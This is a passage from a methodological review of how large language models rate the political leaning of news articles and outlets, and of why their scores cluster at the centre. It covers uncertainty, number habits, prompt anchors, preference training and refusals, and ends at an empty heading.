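The models' labels all place the Guardian further left than the BBC, but they differ on how the war changed the BBC's coverage. The centrist share rose after the war began under Gemini's labels and fell from 64.0% to 53.7% under DeepSeek's.

The study calls Gemini's labels "stable, restrained, and trustworthy". Gemini did rate nearly the same share of the BBC's articles on Israel and Hamas neutral before that war (89.0%) as during it (89.3%). But a scorer that called almost everything neutral would look just as stable, and without human labels the study can't distinguish steady reporting from a scorer that misses changes. DeepSeek isn't always the bolder labeller, either. In Kennedy and colleagues' test, a later version of it had the widest gap of all nine models, so a favoured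 answer may be specific to one version and prompt rather than common to all of a maker's models.

Older models disagreed even more. In May 2024, Buscemi and Proverbio collected 1,000 articles from 40 newspapers in 27 countries for *Large Language Models’ Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers*. Four chatbots scored each article from -10 to +10 on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The prompt required them to give a result even if unsure.

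- ChatGPT-4 gave the great majority of articles 0 on both scales.
- Gemini Pro gave 35% of them -10 on both, the most left-wing and libertarian score possible, and most of the others 0 on both.
- Gemini Pro 1.5 also gave many zeros, but its other scores clustered on the right and authoritarian side, opposite its predecessor's.
- ChatGPT-3.5 spread its scores most widely, with a tendency towards the centre-left.

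Averaging the scores by newspaper hid much of this. Buscemi and Proverbio's chart of single articles showed that Gemini Pro mostly alternated between two answers. In their chart of averages, it seemed to spread the papers across the left half of the scale, because each average reflected how often that paper got the extreme answer.

All four models are long out of date, and nobody rated the articles by hand. The collection software took the longest links on each newspaper's home page without checking for political content, so many of the zeros may have been correct. But the two Gemini models disagreed about where the newspapers stood, so at most one of them can have been right.

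### Rating an outlet by its name

A chatbot that rates an outlet by name relies on what it learned about the outlet in training. Such ratings can agree well with human ones and still misrepresent the centre. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, asked GPT-4 to place 5,877 web addresses on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. They compared its answers with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that reviews news outlets. The rank correlation was 0.89, and GPT-4 placed outlets an average of 0.08 points further left.

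But GPT-4 could also answer "don't know", and it did so for two thirds of the sites. It left 75% of the outlets in the middle three categories unrated, compared with 39% of those on the left and 50% of those on the right. Obscure sites were the most likely to go unrated, but the difference remained after Hernandes and Corsi controlled for popularity. Outlets from the middle categories made up 71% of the full list but only 54% of those that GPT-4 rated. A researcher who dropped the missing ratings would therefore conclude that the media were more polarised than they are. This is the reverse of centre collapse, and it comes from offering a "don't know" answer without checking which outlets receive it.

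In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked several other older models the same kind of question, again using Media Bias/Fact Check as the reference. With three labels, Llama 3 70B labelled 87% of the outlets correctly and used "center" only about 7% more often than the reference did. The smaller Llama 3 8B favoured the left end of the scale. It correctly identified only 19% of the centrist outlets and labelled more than twice as many outlets "left" as the reference did.

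With five labels, even the larger model correctly identified only 5% of the right-center outlets, compared with 78% of the right-wing ones, and it used "center" nearly twice as often as the reference ratings did. The model could therefore seem almost free of concentration on a three-point scale but mislabel nearly all the mildly right-leaning outlets on a five-point one.

### Writing with a slant

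Kennedy and colleagues also tested whether models that label cautiously write cautiously too. They took 1,000 other articles, again balanced, and asked each of the nine models to write four short summaries of every article: one faithful, one centrist, one slanted left and one slanted right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled all the summaries.

| Writer | Left-slanted, labelled left | Right-slanted, labelled right | Centrist, labelled center |
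|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 83% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 61% | 97% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72% | 17% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 53% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 32% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 7% | 91% |
| Phi 4 mini | 17% | 10% | 91% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12% | 7% | 89% |

When a slanted summary did not get the intended label, it usually got "center" and rarely the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that models' writing collapses to the centre, as their labelling does.

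Gemini labelled 95% of Grok's left-slanted summaries left and 83% of its right-slanted ones right, so it does recognise an open slant. The low figures for Qwen and Phi must therefore come largely from the summaries themselves, rather than from Gemini overusing the "center" label. Those summaries had either no slant or one so mild that Gemini missed it. Human readers could tell which, but Kennedy and colleagues had no human labels for the summaries.

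The faithful summaries are not evidence of collapse. Between 38% and 44% of them received the same label as the original article, but Gemini labelled only about 47% of full articles correctly, so even a perfect summary would often have received a different label.

For the commercial models, "collapse" is also too strong a word. When told to slant left, all five produced summaries that Gemini labelled left more than half the time. Slanting right worked less well for every model, and badly for the open-weight ones (whose parameters anyone can download). Grok's 83% shows that the task was possible, but the other models' lower scores could still be partly due to Gemini missing right-wing slant more often than left-wing slant.

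The models rank differently on the two tests. Ministral labelled articles no better than chance but was by far the best open-weight model at slanting a summary left. Llama was the best open-weight labeller but managed only 25% at slanting left. Grok wrote the most clearly slanted summaries but came fourth at labelling. Kennedy and colleagues suggest safety training as a common cause, but it would have to affect labelling and writing very differently within the same model.

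## Finding the cause: uncertainty, number habits and the prompt

A scorer can favour the middle even when political caution plays no part. The clock drawings that Zhang and colleagues used have no political content, and the prompt described all six scores, yet GPT-5 gave too few 0s and 5s. Scores can cluster this way because of uncertainty about the text, software that keeps only one answer, a habit of giving certain numbers, or something in the prompt. Researchers can test for each cause separately.

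### When the centre is the safest guess

Suppose a scorer reads a short quotation about a protest and judges it 45% likely to be left-wing, 10% likely to be centrist and 45% likely to be right-wing. With left coded as -1, centre as 0 and right as +1, its three possible answers compare like this:

| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Expected distance from the truth | Expected squared distance |
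|---|---|---|---|
| Left (-1) | 45% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Centre (0) | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right (+1) | 45% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

An answer of "left" is one point off if the text is centrist and two points off if it is right-wing, so its expected distance is 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.0. An answer of "centre" is never more than one point off, and its expected distance is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. "Centre" is therefore the answer that minimises the expected distance from the true label, even though it is the least likely label.

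On this three-point scale, the centre has the smallest expected distance whenever neither side is more than 50% likely. Squared distance penalises large errors more heavily, so it favours the centre even more. A text that is 70% likely to be left-wing, 5% centrist and 25% right-wing should still get a 0 (an expected squared distance of 0.95, against 1.05 for "left"). If only exact matches count, the centre is a poor choice in both cases.

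A chatbot can learn to give middle scores without doing this arithmetic. If its training rewarded ratings close to those of human raters, it would have received more reward for middle scores on difficult texts. The example shows that middle scores can be sensible, but not that any particular chatbot gives them for this reason.

The same effect appears across a whole collection. Let Y be the true position of a text and X the text itself. The best guess by squared distance is E[Y|X], the average position of all texts that look like this one. The variance of these guesses (the square of their standard deviation) follows a standard identity:

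Var(E[Y|X]) = Var(Y) − E[Var(Y|X)]

The best guesses vary less than the true values, and the difference is the average uncertainty left after reading the texts. When the texts reveal less, the guesses are closer together.

In a hypothetical collection, half the articles are left-wing (-1) and half are right-wing (+1), so the true positions have a variance of 1. If the full articles let a scorer identify the side with 90% confidence, its best guesses are -0.8 and +0.8, with a variance of 0.64. If the headlines alone allow only 60% confidence, the best guesses are -0.2 and +0.2, with a variance of 0.04. After rounding to whole numbers, the full articles get -1 or +1 and every headline gets 0. Uncertainty and rounding alone therefore produce complete centre collapse in the headline scores, even though none of the articles is centrist.

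If a scorer always makes the best guess, its calibration slope equals the share of the variation that can be predicted from the text, which here is 0.64 for articles and 0.04 for headlines. A low slope alone therefore doesn't show that a scorer has a bad habit.

The reverse slope, obtained by predicting the labels from the scores, is more useful here. It is exactly 1 for a best guesser, however uncertain, so it does not reflect compression that comes from uncertainty alone. The invented centre-collapsed scorer has a reverse slope of 1.07, so uncertainty could account for nearly all of its compression. The invented scorer with endpoint compression has a reverse slope of 1.39, so its scores are closer together than its uncertainty justifies.

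This check assumes that the scorer expects roughly the mix of texts in the test set. A scorer that expects mostly centrist news would reasonably give scores closer to the centre, and its reverse slope on a balanced set would be above 1.

### The same pull in human raters

People's judgements show the same pull. When people estimate the lengths of lines, they overestimate short ones and underestimate long ones. In *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment* (2021), Xiang, Graeber and colleagues tested a Bayesian explanation, in which a person starts from what is typical and moves away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. People's confidence strongly predicted how far their judgements moved towards the average.

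Igor Douven made a related argument about rating scales in 2018. *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings* (2026), a study of speech that listeners come to hear as song, summarises him as arguing that answers near the middle can be a rational response to uncertainty, though researchers often attribute them to indecision or bias. An extreme answer usually requires strong evidence. An ambiguous item, competing interpretations or doubts about one's own judgement all weaken the evidence, and a middling answer accurately reflects that.

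In the line experiments, judgements shift towards the average of the lines, not the midpoint of a scale. By the same logic, an uncertain political scorer's ratings should shift towards the average lean of the texts it expects. If it expects news to lean slightly left, its scores for unclear texts will cluster slightly left of zero.

Best guesses also have the same average as the truth, so uncertainty alone can't shift a collection's average unless the scorer has the wrong expectations. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), a second study of the baseball comments, compared two prompts and three models on nearly 10,000 comments. Excluding the smallest model, the share of scores within one point of the fan's own rating varied only from 67% to 69% across prompts and models.

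The text made far more difference. With the best combination of prompt and model, 86% of scores were within one point when the comment contained only positive sentiment words, compared with 58% when it contained no sentiment words and 44% when it contained only negative ones. Scores were also more often within one point when the model labelled its own confidence as high (75%) rather than medium (45%).

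This fits the idea that the text limits what a scorer can know, but the model also scored lower than the fans overall, rather than just closer to the average. Fans' ratings averaged about 7.7 out of 10, and the model's averaged 0.83 points less. Some of the gap may come from complaints that hardly affected a fan's own rating, but Hong and colleagues also suggest that models have learned from online reviews that negative words go with low scores. A political scorer could have a similar fault if it treated any criticism of the police as left-wing, and more text would not necessarily correct it.

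To test for uncertainty, a researcher can score the same articles from the headline alone, then with the opening paragraph added, and then in full. If uncertainty caused the central scores, they should move towards the correct side as the text grows. The added text should come from the article itself, since including the outlet's name could lead the scorer to rate the outlet's reputation. Scoring the headline with an unrelated weather report attached would show whether length alone moves the scores. If the full articles still score 0 and human readers can place them easily, uncertainty is probably not the main cause.

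### What is lost when only one answer survives

A scorer may detect a leaning that the recorded score doesn't show. In this example, the model's most probable answer is 0 for all three texts:

| | Left (-1) | Centre (0) | Right (+1) | Recorded score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0 | -0.40 |
| Text B | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0 | +0.40 |
| Text C | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

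The model assigns almost no probability to right-leaning scores for text A or to left-leaning scores for text B, and it assigns a high probability to a centrist score for text C. Software that keeps only the most probable answer records the same score for all three, so no later analysis of the scores can recover the difference.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two texts can get the same score despite having different probabilities and different amounts of uncertainty. It also shows that the weighted average can separate such texts, which is why it is a common remedy.

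But the average can also hide differences between texts. The protest quotation, at 45% left, 10% centre and 45% right, averages 0, just like text C, even though the model rates the quotation as almost certainly partisan and text C as almost certainly centrist. Saving the probability of every answer preserves that distinction.

*TrustJudge* also measured how often single scores conflict with direct comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B rated chatbot answers one at a time and then compared them in pairs. The scores and comparisons conflicted for 23.3% of the pairs, including those in which both answers had the same score but one won the comparison. With the study's own method, conflicts fell to 14.9%. That method combines weighted averages with a 100-point scale and a different way of settling ties in comparisons, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the probabilities.

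How much information averaging can recover depends on the model. Licht and colleagues had two Llama models rate the fear of immigration in survey responses from 1 to 9. Both models gave 6 very often. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, spread its probability over several numbers, so averaging smoothed out its scores. The 70-billion-parameter model put much more of its probability on its top answer, and averaging changed its scores less. If a model puts 99% of its probability on 0, there is almost no other information to recover, whether or not that confidence is justified.

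The probabilities can show whether this is the cause. A researcher takes the texts that scored 0 and compares the probabilities for those labelled left-wing with the probabilities for those labelled right-wing. If the left-wing texts have clearly more probability on the left of the scale, the scorer detected the leaning and the recording method discarded it. If the two groups look the same, the problem arose before the score was recorded. The comparison is valid only if the model puts most of its probability on the permitted answers.

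When a company doesn't reveal the probabilities, the researcher can ask the same question repeatedly, with random variation switched on, and count the answers. Stureborg and colleagues did this with GPT-4, averaging ten answers.

### Favourite numbers

Some numbers are more common than others in the text a model learns from. Licht and colleagues report that "25 percent" appears about five million times in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and 24 or 26 percent about a million times. A scorer uncertain whether to answer 24 or 25 would therefore tend to answer 25.

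Models may also copy how people use a scale. Stureborg and colleagues note that their models almost never gave scores from 1 to 60 out of 100, a range that academic markers also seldom use. If copying is the reason, the models were following school marking conventions more than the scale in the prompt.

Different models favour different numbers. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five small open models for a random number within the range of a scoring scale and read the probability of each answer. A model with no habits would make every number equally likely. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest number, and Gemma favoured both the highest and the lowest. Qwen and Mistral tended to choose 1, but had different favourites on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the instructions for a scoring task also changed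 the models' habits considerably, so a researcher has to measure the habit with the same scale and task as the real study.

None of the habits they describe is a preference for the midpoint, which counts against number preference as a general explanation of centre collapse. Number preference also failed to explain a cluster of scores in their own data. When the models rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers from 0 to 4, all except Prometheus gave most answers a 3. But the models did not favour 3 in the random-number test, so correcting for their number habits made a score of 3 even more likely.

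Asato and colleagues blame the models' limited ability, but uncertainty could produce the same result. In the human ratings, higher scores were more common than lower ones, so 3 was a safe guess for a model that could not tell good answers from very good ones.

Number habits mattered more in another task, rating how similar two sentences are. After the team corrected for Llama's habits, the rank correlation between its scores and human ratings rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models gained 0.06 or less, so a strong number habit in one model is little evidence of a strong habit in another.

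The simplest check is to score a text with no content. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as part of a method for correcting a model's answers. As Asato and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces the text with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. Any preference for a label must come from the model or the prompt, because the replacement has no content to rate.

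For political leaning, this test has a weakness, because "neutral" is a reasonable answer to a blank. On a scale from -2 to +2, a score of -1 for a blank reveals a habit, but a score of 0 could mean either that the model favours that number or that it correctly treated the blank as neutral. Comparing two numberings of the scale can separate these explanations. The number 3 means centrist on a scale from 1 to 5 but far left on a scale from 3 to 7. If scores for the blank and the unclear texts move from 3 to 5 along with the centre, the scorer favours the meaning, but if they stay at 3, it favours the number.

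Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested the influence of numbers by reversing scales, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted the reversed scores back and compared them with the originals. Models change some scores even when the prompt stays the same, so the team ran the original prompt twice as a baseline.

For news summaries, Gemma 4 31B matched its own scores 98% of the time when given the original prompt again, but only 81% of the time after the reversal. GPT-5.4's figures were 86% and 82%. Gemma's drop was four times as large, but without the repeat runs as a baseline, the two models would have looked equally sensitive to the reversal. Across seven models and five collections of texts, the drop exceeded two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations.

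On one set of summaries, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 87% of the time when it repeated the reversed prompt, nearly as often as with the original (90%), but its scores in the two directions matched only 65% of the time. Erratic scoring alone therefore doesn't explain the mismatch. The model may favour certain numbers, or it may sometimes slip back into treating 5 as the best score, and reversing the scale can't show which. Reversal also can't reveal a preference for the middle number, because 3 stays in the middle of a reversed five-point scale.

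Reversal affected six of the seven models least when they judged whether a summary agreed with its source, and most when they judged its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a criterion is more robust if the model can check it against something, though they note exceptions. Political leaning is closer to coherence, since an article seldom comes with anything to check its leaning against.

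### Anchors in the prompt

A prompt can pull scores towards a particular score even when the text and the scale stay the same. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group used a chatbot to grade a financial assistant. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points to the prompt, the scores of unrelated answers changed.

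They then changed one part of a scoring prompt at a time. The original prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5, used ordinary numerals and contained no reference answer. These are the percentages of 2,780 chatbot answers whose score changed:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores described from 5 to 1 | 24% | 24% | 29% | 46% | 31% |
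| Scores described in random order | 23% | 31% | 26% | 35% | 28% |
| Letters E to A instead of 1 to 5 | 18% | 20% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Roman numerals instead of 1 to 5 | 17% | 20% | 29% | 33% | 22% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 added | 46% | 39% | 38% | 36% | 35% |

Some of these changes would have happened anyway. The study did not run the original prompt a second time as a baseline, and a model can give different scores to the same text even with random variation switched off. When Kim and colleagues repeated an unchanged prompt on answers from the same collection, GPT-4o-mini changed 6% of its scores and GPT-5-mini changed 19%. Ordinary inconsistency may therefore account for a good deal of the 17% and 18% figures for GPT-4o.

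The changes from reordering were also small. When the descriptions ran from 5 to 1, the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by an average of 1.2 points, and the model's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.58. Many of the changed answers were probably borderline cases. The order of the descriptions and the names of the scores had little effect on the overall distribution, except for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model. Changing them is therefore unlikely to create or remove a large concentration of scores in a capable model, though it can make individual scores unreliable.

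The reference answer had a larger effect, but the last row of the table combines two changes, because the model is shown both a good answer and the number 5. A change in scores doesn't necessarily make them worse, and here the good answer probably helped, since the scores agreed better with human ratings.

Reference answers with lower scores are better evidence of anchoring. When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give other answers similar scores. If the only worked example in a political prompt is a balanced article scored 0, it could pull the scores of other articles towards 0 in the same way. Li and colleagues tested only how models score the quality of chatbot answers, so the size of the effect in political scoring is uncertain.

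A scorer's earlier answers can also anchor its later ones. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate a summary's coherence, factual consistency and other qualities in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. The first score was in the model's context when it generated the second, and apparently influenced it too much.

GPT-3.5's coherence scores also correlated better with expert ratings when coherence came first in the reply (0.40) than when it came third (0.36). A prompt that asks for economic and social leaning together could have the same problem. A neutral economic score might draw the social score towards neutral, even for an article that takes a strong position on abortion.

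Changing the score of an example is the most direct test for an anchor. The researcher chooses an example text that could plausibly score -1 or 0, gives it one score in the first run and the other in the second, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. This avoids the mixture of changes in Li and colleagues' last comparison. If the scores of other articles shift in the same direction as the example's score, and by more than they differ between two runs of an unchanged prompt, the example is an anchor. Describing the scale from right to left tests the effect of order in the same way, and asking for each score in a separate reply shows how much earlier scores affected later ones.

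## Finding the cause: hedging, safety tuning and refusals

A scorer may also choose the centre because its developer trained it to be careful about politics. Kennedy and colleagues call this "one possible explanation" in their results but treat it as established in their conclusion, although they tested only finished models.

Such training could lead to neutral ratings in three ways. Human raters may reward balanced answers, and the model may then favour balance when scoring too. Training on human preferences may narrow a model's range of answers on every subject, including politics. Or the model may decline to rate a text, and a zero replaces the missing rating.

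### Rewards for balanced answers

Developers build a chatbot in stages. Training on a huge collection of text produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* then shows the model examples of good replies. In *preference training*, people compare two replies to the same request, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers can teach caution in either of the last two stages, so outsiders can't easily separate safety training from the rest.

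Suppose raters compare two answers to the question "Should the minimum wage go up?" and usually prefer the one that covers both sides, so the chatbot learns to write balanced answers. A researcher then asks it to rate an editorial that demands a higher minimum wage. If the chatbot has learned to sound balanced whenever the minimum wage comes up, it may answer 0, the midpoint. But if it has learned only to keep its own opinion out of its replies, it can still rate the editorial as left-wing.

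*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides evidence for the first part of this explanation. It traces stylistic biases in preference models, which learn to predict what raters will like, to quirks in the human comparisons, and concludes that standard preference training magnifies them. Training could magnify a mild preference for balance in the same way, but it is still a guess that learning to write balanced answers leads a model to give neutral ratings.

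Developers say they want balanced political answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes rewarding Claude for replies that fit a list of character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) checks ChatGPT's replies for faults such as presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and declining political questions without a good reason.

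These policies cover what a chatbot tells users about politics, not how it rates other people's texts. If anything, OpenAI's policies favour accurate scoring, because a user who asks for a rating wants one that fits the text, and OpenAI treats an unjustified refusal as a fault.

Some models that have been through this kind of training readily rate texts as partisan. GPT-4o placed Fox News well to the right of centre in the television study. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* drew on OpenAI's report to define four signs of a one-sided reply, and had three chatbots look for them in replies from 13 models. Even when the user had revealed no opinion or identity, the judges found slanted framing in more than half the replies from nearly every model in each policy area. The judges may have been too quick to see slant, since the published human check covered the stance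 scores and not the four signs, but they clearly weren't reluctant in general to call a text one-sided.

### A narrower range of answers

Preference training can also reduce variety without any rule about politics. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a human preference for familiar, predictable text, which they call *typicality bias*. From HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, they took 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same request and had the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each reply was by the probability a base model assigned to its wording.

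Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where 0 would mean no preference. The study then derives what ideal preference training would do to the probability of each answer:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the new model close to the base model. When α is above zero, γ is above 1, and the most likely answers gain probability while the others lose it. If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only this sharpening changes their relative probabilities.

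Suppose a base model gives an ambiguous article a 30% chance of being left-wing, 60% of being centrist and 10% of being right-wing, and raters would accept any of the three scores. Sharpening changes the probabilities like this:

| | Left (-1) | Centre (0) | Right (+1) | Most probable score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0 | -0.20 |
| γ = 2 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 0 | -0.17 |
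| γ = 4 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0 | -0.06 |

For example, when γ = 2, squaring the three probabilities gives 0.09, 0.36 and 0.01. Dividing each square by their total, 0.46, gives the second row.

The most probable score is 0 in every row, because raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order. Software that keeps only the most probable score would therefore have recorded 0 for the base model too. Sharpening does affect random draws, which would return a partisan score 40% of the time before training and 6% afterwards, and it pulls the weighted average towards 0. But it can't by itself change an article's most probable score from -1 to 0. It also has no built-in bias towards the centre, so if the base model's most probable score had been +1, the same training would have made +1 more likely.

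This calculation treats the score as the whole reply. When a model writes out its reasoning first, training also makes the most typical line of reasoning more likely, and that reasoning may not lead to the score that was most probable overall. The formula also predicts less narrowing when one score is clearly right, because the second factor then favours that score. Scores for an openly partisan editorial should therefore narrow less than scores for an ambiguous report.

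The penalty itself can add to the narrowing. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows mathematically that the penalty can pass on the base model's biases and, in extreme cases, eliminate minority answers, even if the training signal represents human preferences perfectly. If 60% of readers considered an article centrist and 40% considered it left-wing, a model trained with this penalty might call it centrist every time.

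### Evidence from base and tuned models

Comparisons between training stages suggest that preference training makes answers less varied. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, got answers that all had the same meaning. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a factual question should usually get the same answer every time.

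The failure is clearer when a model is supposed to vary its answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the model's internal scores made one option over a million times as likely as another. The study traces the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

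This makes repeating a question and counting the answers less informative for a researcher who can't see a model's probabilities. Ten zeros in a row may mean that the model classes the text as clearly centrist, or only that training has removed nearly all variation from its answers.

*Verbalized Sampling* asked tuned models for several answers along with their probabilities, which restored about two thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. A tuned model therefore retains many alternatives that it seldom gives when asked for a single answer. The same may not be true of political scores, because a text usually has only one or two defensible ratings, while a story can have many good endings.

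Researchers also can't assume that a tuned model gives too narrow a range of scores. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers could be more or less varied than the human texts they were meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning could correct either too much or too little variety.

A preference for the middle also appears outside politics. GPT-5 avoided the ends of the scale with the clock drawings too, even without the medical wording. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), models offered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" tended to choose "Maybe", although some also favoured "No" in certain languages. This looks like hedging, but position could also contribute if "Maybe" was the third option in the prompt, because the same study found that most models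 preferred an option labelled C whatever it stood for. A political prompt that lists "left", "right" and "centre" in that order would have the same ambiguity, which changing the order would help to resolve.

### Refusals that turn into zeros

A refusal can accidentally become a neutral score. The model may write 0 because the prompt requires a number. Or it may reply that it can't rate the text, and the software, finding no number, fills in a default of 0. The same can happen when a content filter blocks the reply. In each case, the zero in the spreadsheet looks the same as a real rating.

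Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) show in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* that missing answers can be common. They asked three open-weight models to rate the political bias and credibility of 47 American and German news outlets. Each model received 7,520 prompts, which gave only the outlet's name and country and required the model to choose one of the listed labels. The political bias prompts had no "cannot tell" option.

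| Model | Valid labels at first | Main reason for missing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | None missing |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98.9% | Labels that were not on the scale |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.3% | Refusals |

GPT-OSS failed to give a valid label about 650 times, always because it refused. The reasons included a lack of knowledge about the outlet as well as safety restrictions, so the 91.3% doesn't measure caution alone. The team eventually obtained labels for all but 68 prompts. The model refused all ten repetitions of a question about an outlet in only five cases, which suggests that most refusals were not firm.

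Recording the first refusals as neutral would have changed the results considerably. Experts at Media Bias/Fact Check rated 7 of the 47 outlets (15%) as centrist. If GPT-OSS had agreed with the experts whenever it answered, and its first refusals had been spread evenly across outlets and questions, counting those refusals as neutral would have raised its neutral share from 15% to 22%.

GPT-OSS initially gave a valid label to 93.6% of the English prompts but only 89.0% of the German ones. Counting refusals as neutral would therefore have made the model seem more centrist in German, even if its actual ratings were identical in both languages.

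Wenzel Neves and colleagues found no sign of concentration in the ratings they did obtain. The models' ratings were more spread out than the experts' on both political bias and factual reporting, though this is a judgement from their charts of 47 well-known outlets. Some explanations from two of the models also refer to published ratings, such as those of AllSides, so those models' ratings may partly repeat them.

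### When declining is the better answer

In the outlet-rating study with the most sites, refusals came from a lack of knowledge. In the 2025 update of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, given only each site's web address. The prompt told the models to return -1 if they had no knowledge of a site.

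Larger models declined to rate sites, by returning -1, more often than smaller models from the same company. All the models declined more often when a site was less popular, and only 3,077 sites (40.9%) received a rating from all nine. Caution about politics is unlikely to explain this, because the prompt gave ignorance as the only reason to decline and the researchers had switched off Google's safety filters.

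Yang and Menczer checked 200 of the sites by hand and found that, within each family, smaller models more often mistook a site for another organisation or rated one they had failed to identify, so they did not know more about the sites. The address aldf.com, for example, belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, but five models rated it as the Animal Legal Defense Fund, and OpenAI's o1-mini took it for an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation". GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash returned -1, the only correct answer for a model that did not know the site.

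The six mistaken ratings for aldf.com ranged from 0.7 to 1. So a model that guesses doesn't necessarily choose the midpoint, and a set of scores without zeros or refusals may still contain many guesses. Guesses are harder to find than refusals because they look like ordinary ratings.

Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, repeated the design with Bangladesh's 20 leading outlets. They contradict themselves on model size, reporting in the abstract that larger models often refuse and in the introduction that larger models rate more outlets. Their charts mostly support the abstract, since only those for GPT-4 and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models extend down to -1. The human experts answered -1 for outlets they didn't know, and Prama and Islam left those answers out of the average.

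### What the fallback value does to a result

How refusals are recorded matters most when one side's texts draw more of them. In a hypothetical example, a scorer is given 100 articles, of which 40 are left-wing (-1), 20 centrist (0) and 40 right-wing (+1). It refuses to rate 5 of the left-wing articles and 15 of the right-wing ones, perhaps because the right-wing ones quote more violent language, and it rates the other 80 correctly.

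| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Neutral share | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| True positions, for comparison | 20% | 0 |
| Entered as 0 | 40% | -0.10 |
| Left out | 25% | -0.13 |
| Entered as -1, a code for "no answer", and averaged by mistake | 20% | -0.30 |

Recording refusals as zeros doubles the neutral share. Leaving them out brings the neutral share closer to its true value but makes the average slightly less accurate, because the remaining articles include 35 from the left and only 25 from the right. Recording them as -1, as in the last row, is the most dangerous option, because -1 is an obvious error code on a scale from 0 to 1 but an ordinary left-wing rating on a signed scale. Using a word such as "none" avoids this confusion.

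Researchers should record refusals in their own column so they can calculate how much the refusals could change the average. The average would be -0.30 if all 20 missing articles were left-wing and +0.10 if all were right-wing. This range includes the true value of 0, whereas a single figure of -0.10 or -0.13 would suggest a leftward lean that isn't there.

When the texts are chatbot replies, the scorer may correctly rate a refusal as neutral, because declining to answer takes no side. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* leaves political refusals out of its average stance scores for the models under test. When models played a political character in the study, Mistral Small refused between 4.1% and 4.9% of requests in each condition, and every other model refused less than 0.5%. Scoring these refusals as 0 would have changed the averages little. At a 4.9% refusal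 rate, for example, an average of +5 on the study's scale from -10 to +10 would fall only to about +4.8.

To test whether a model is giving zeros in place of refusals, a researcher can add "cannot tell" to the permitted answers and score the same texts again. If many zeros become "cannot tell", they were probably not judgements that the text was balanced. The researcher should also keep every raw reply.

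### Testing the same model before and after tuning

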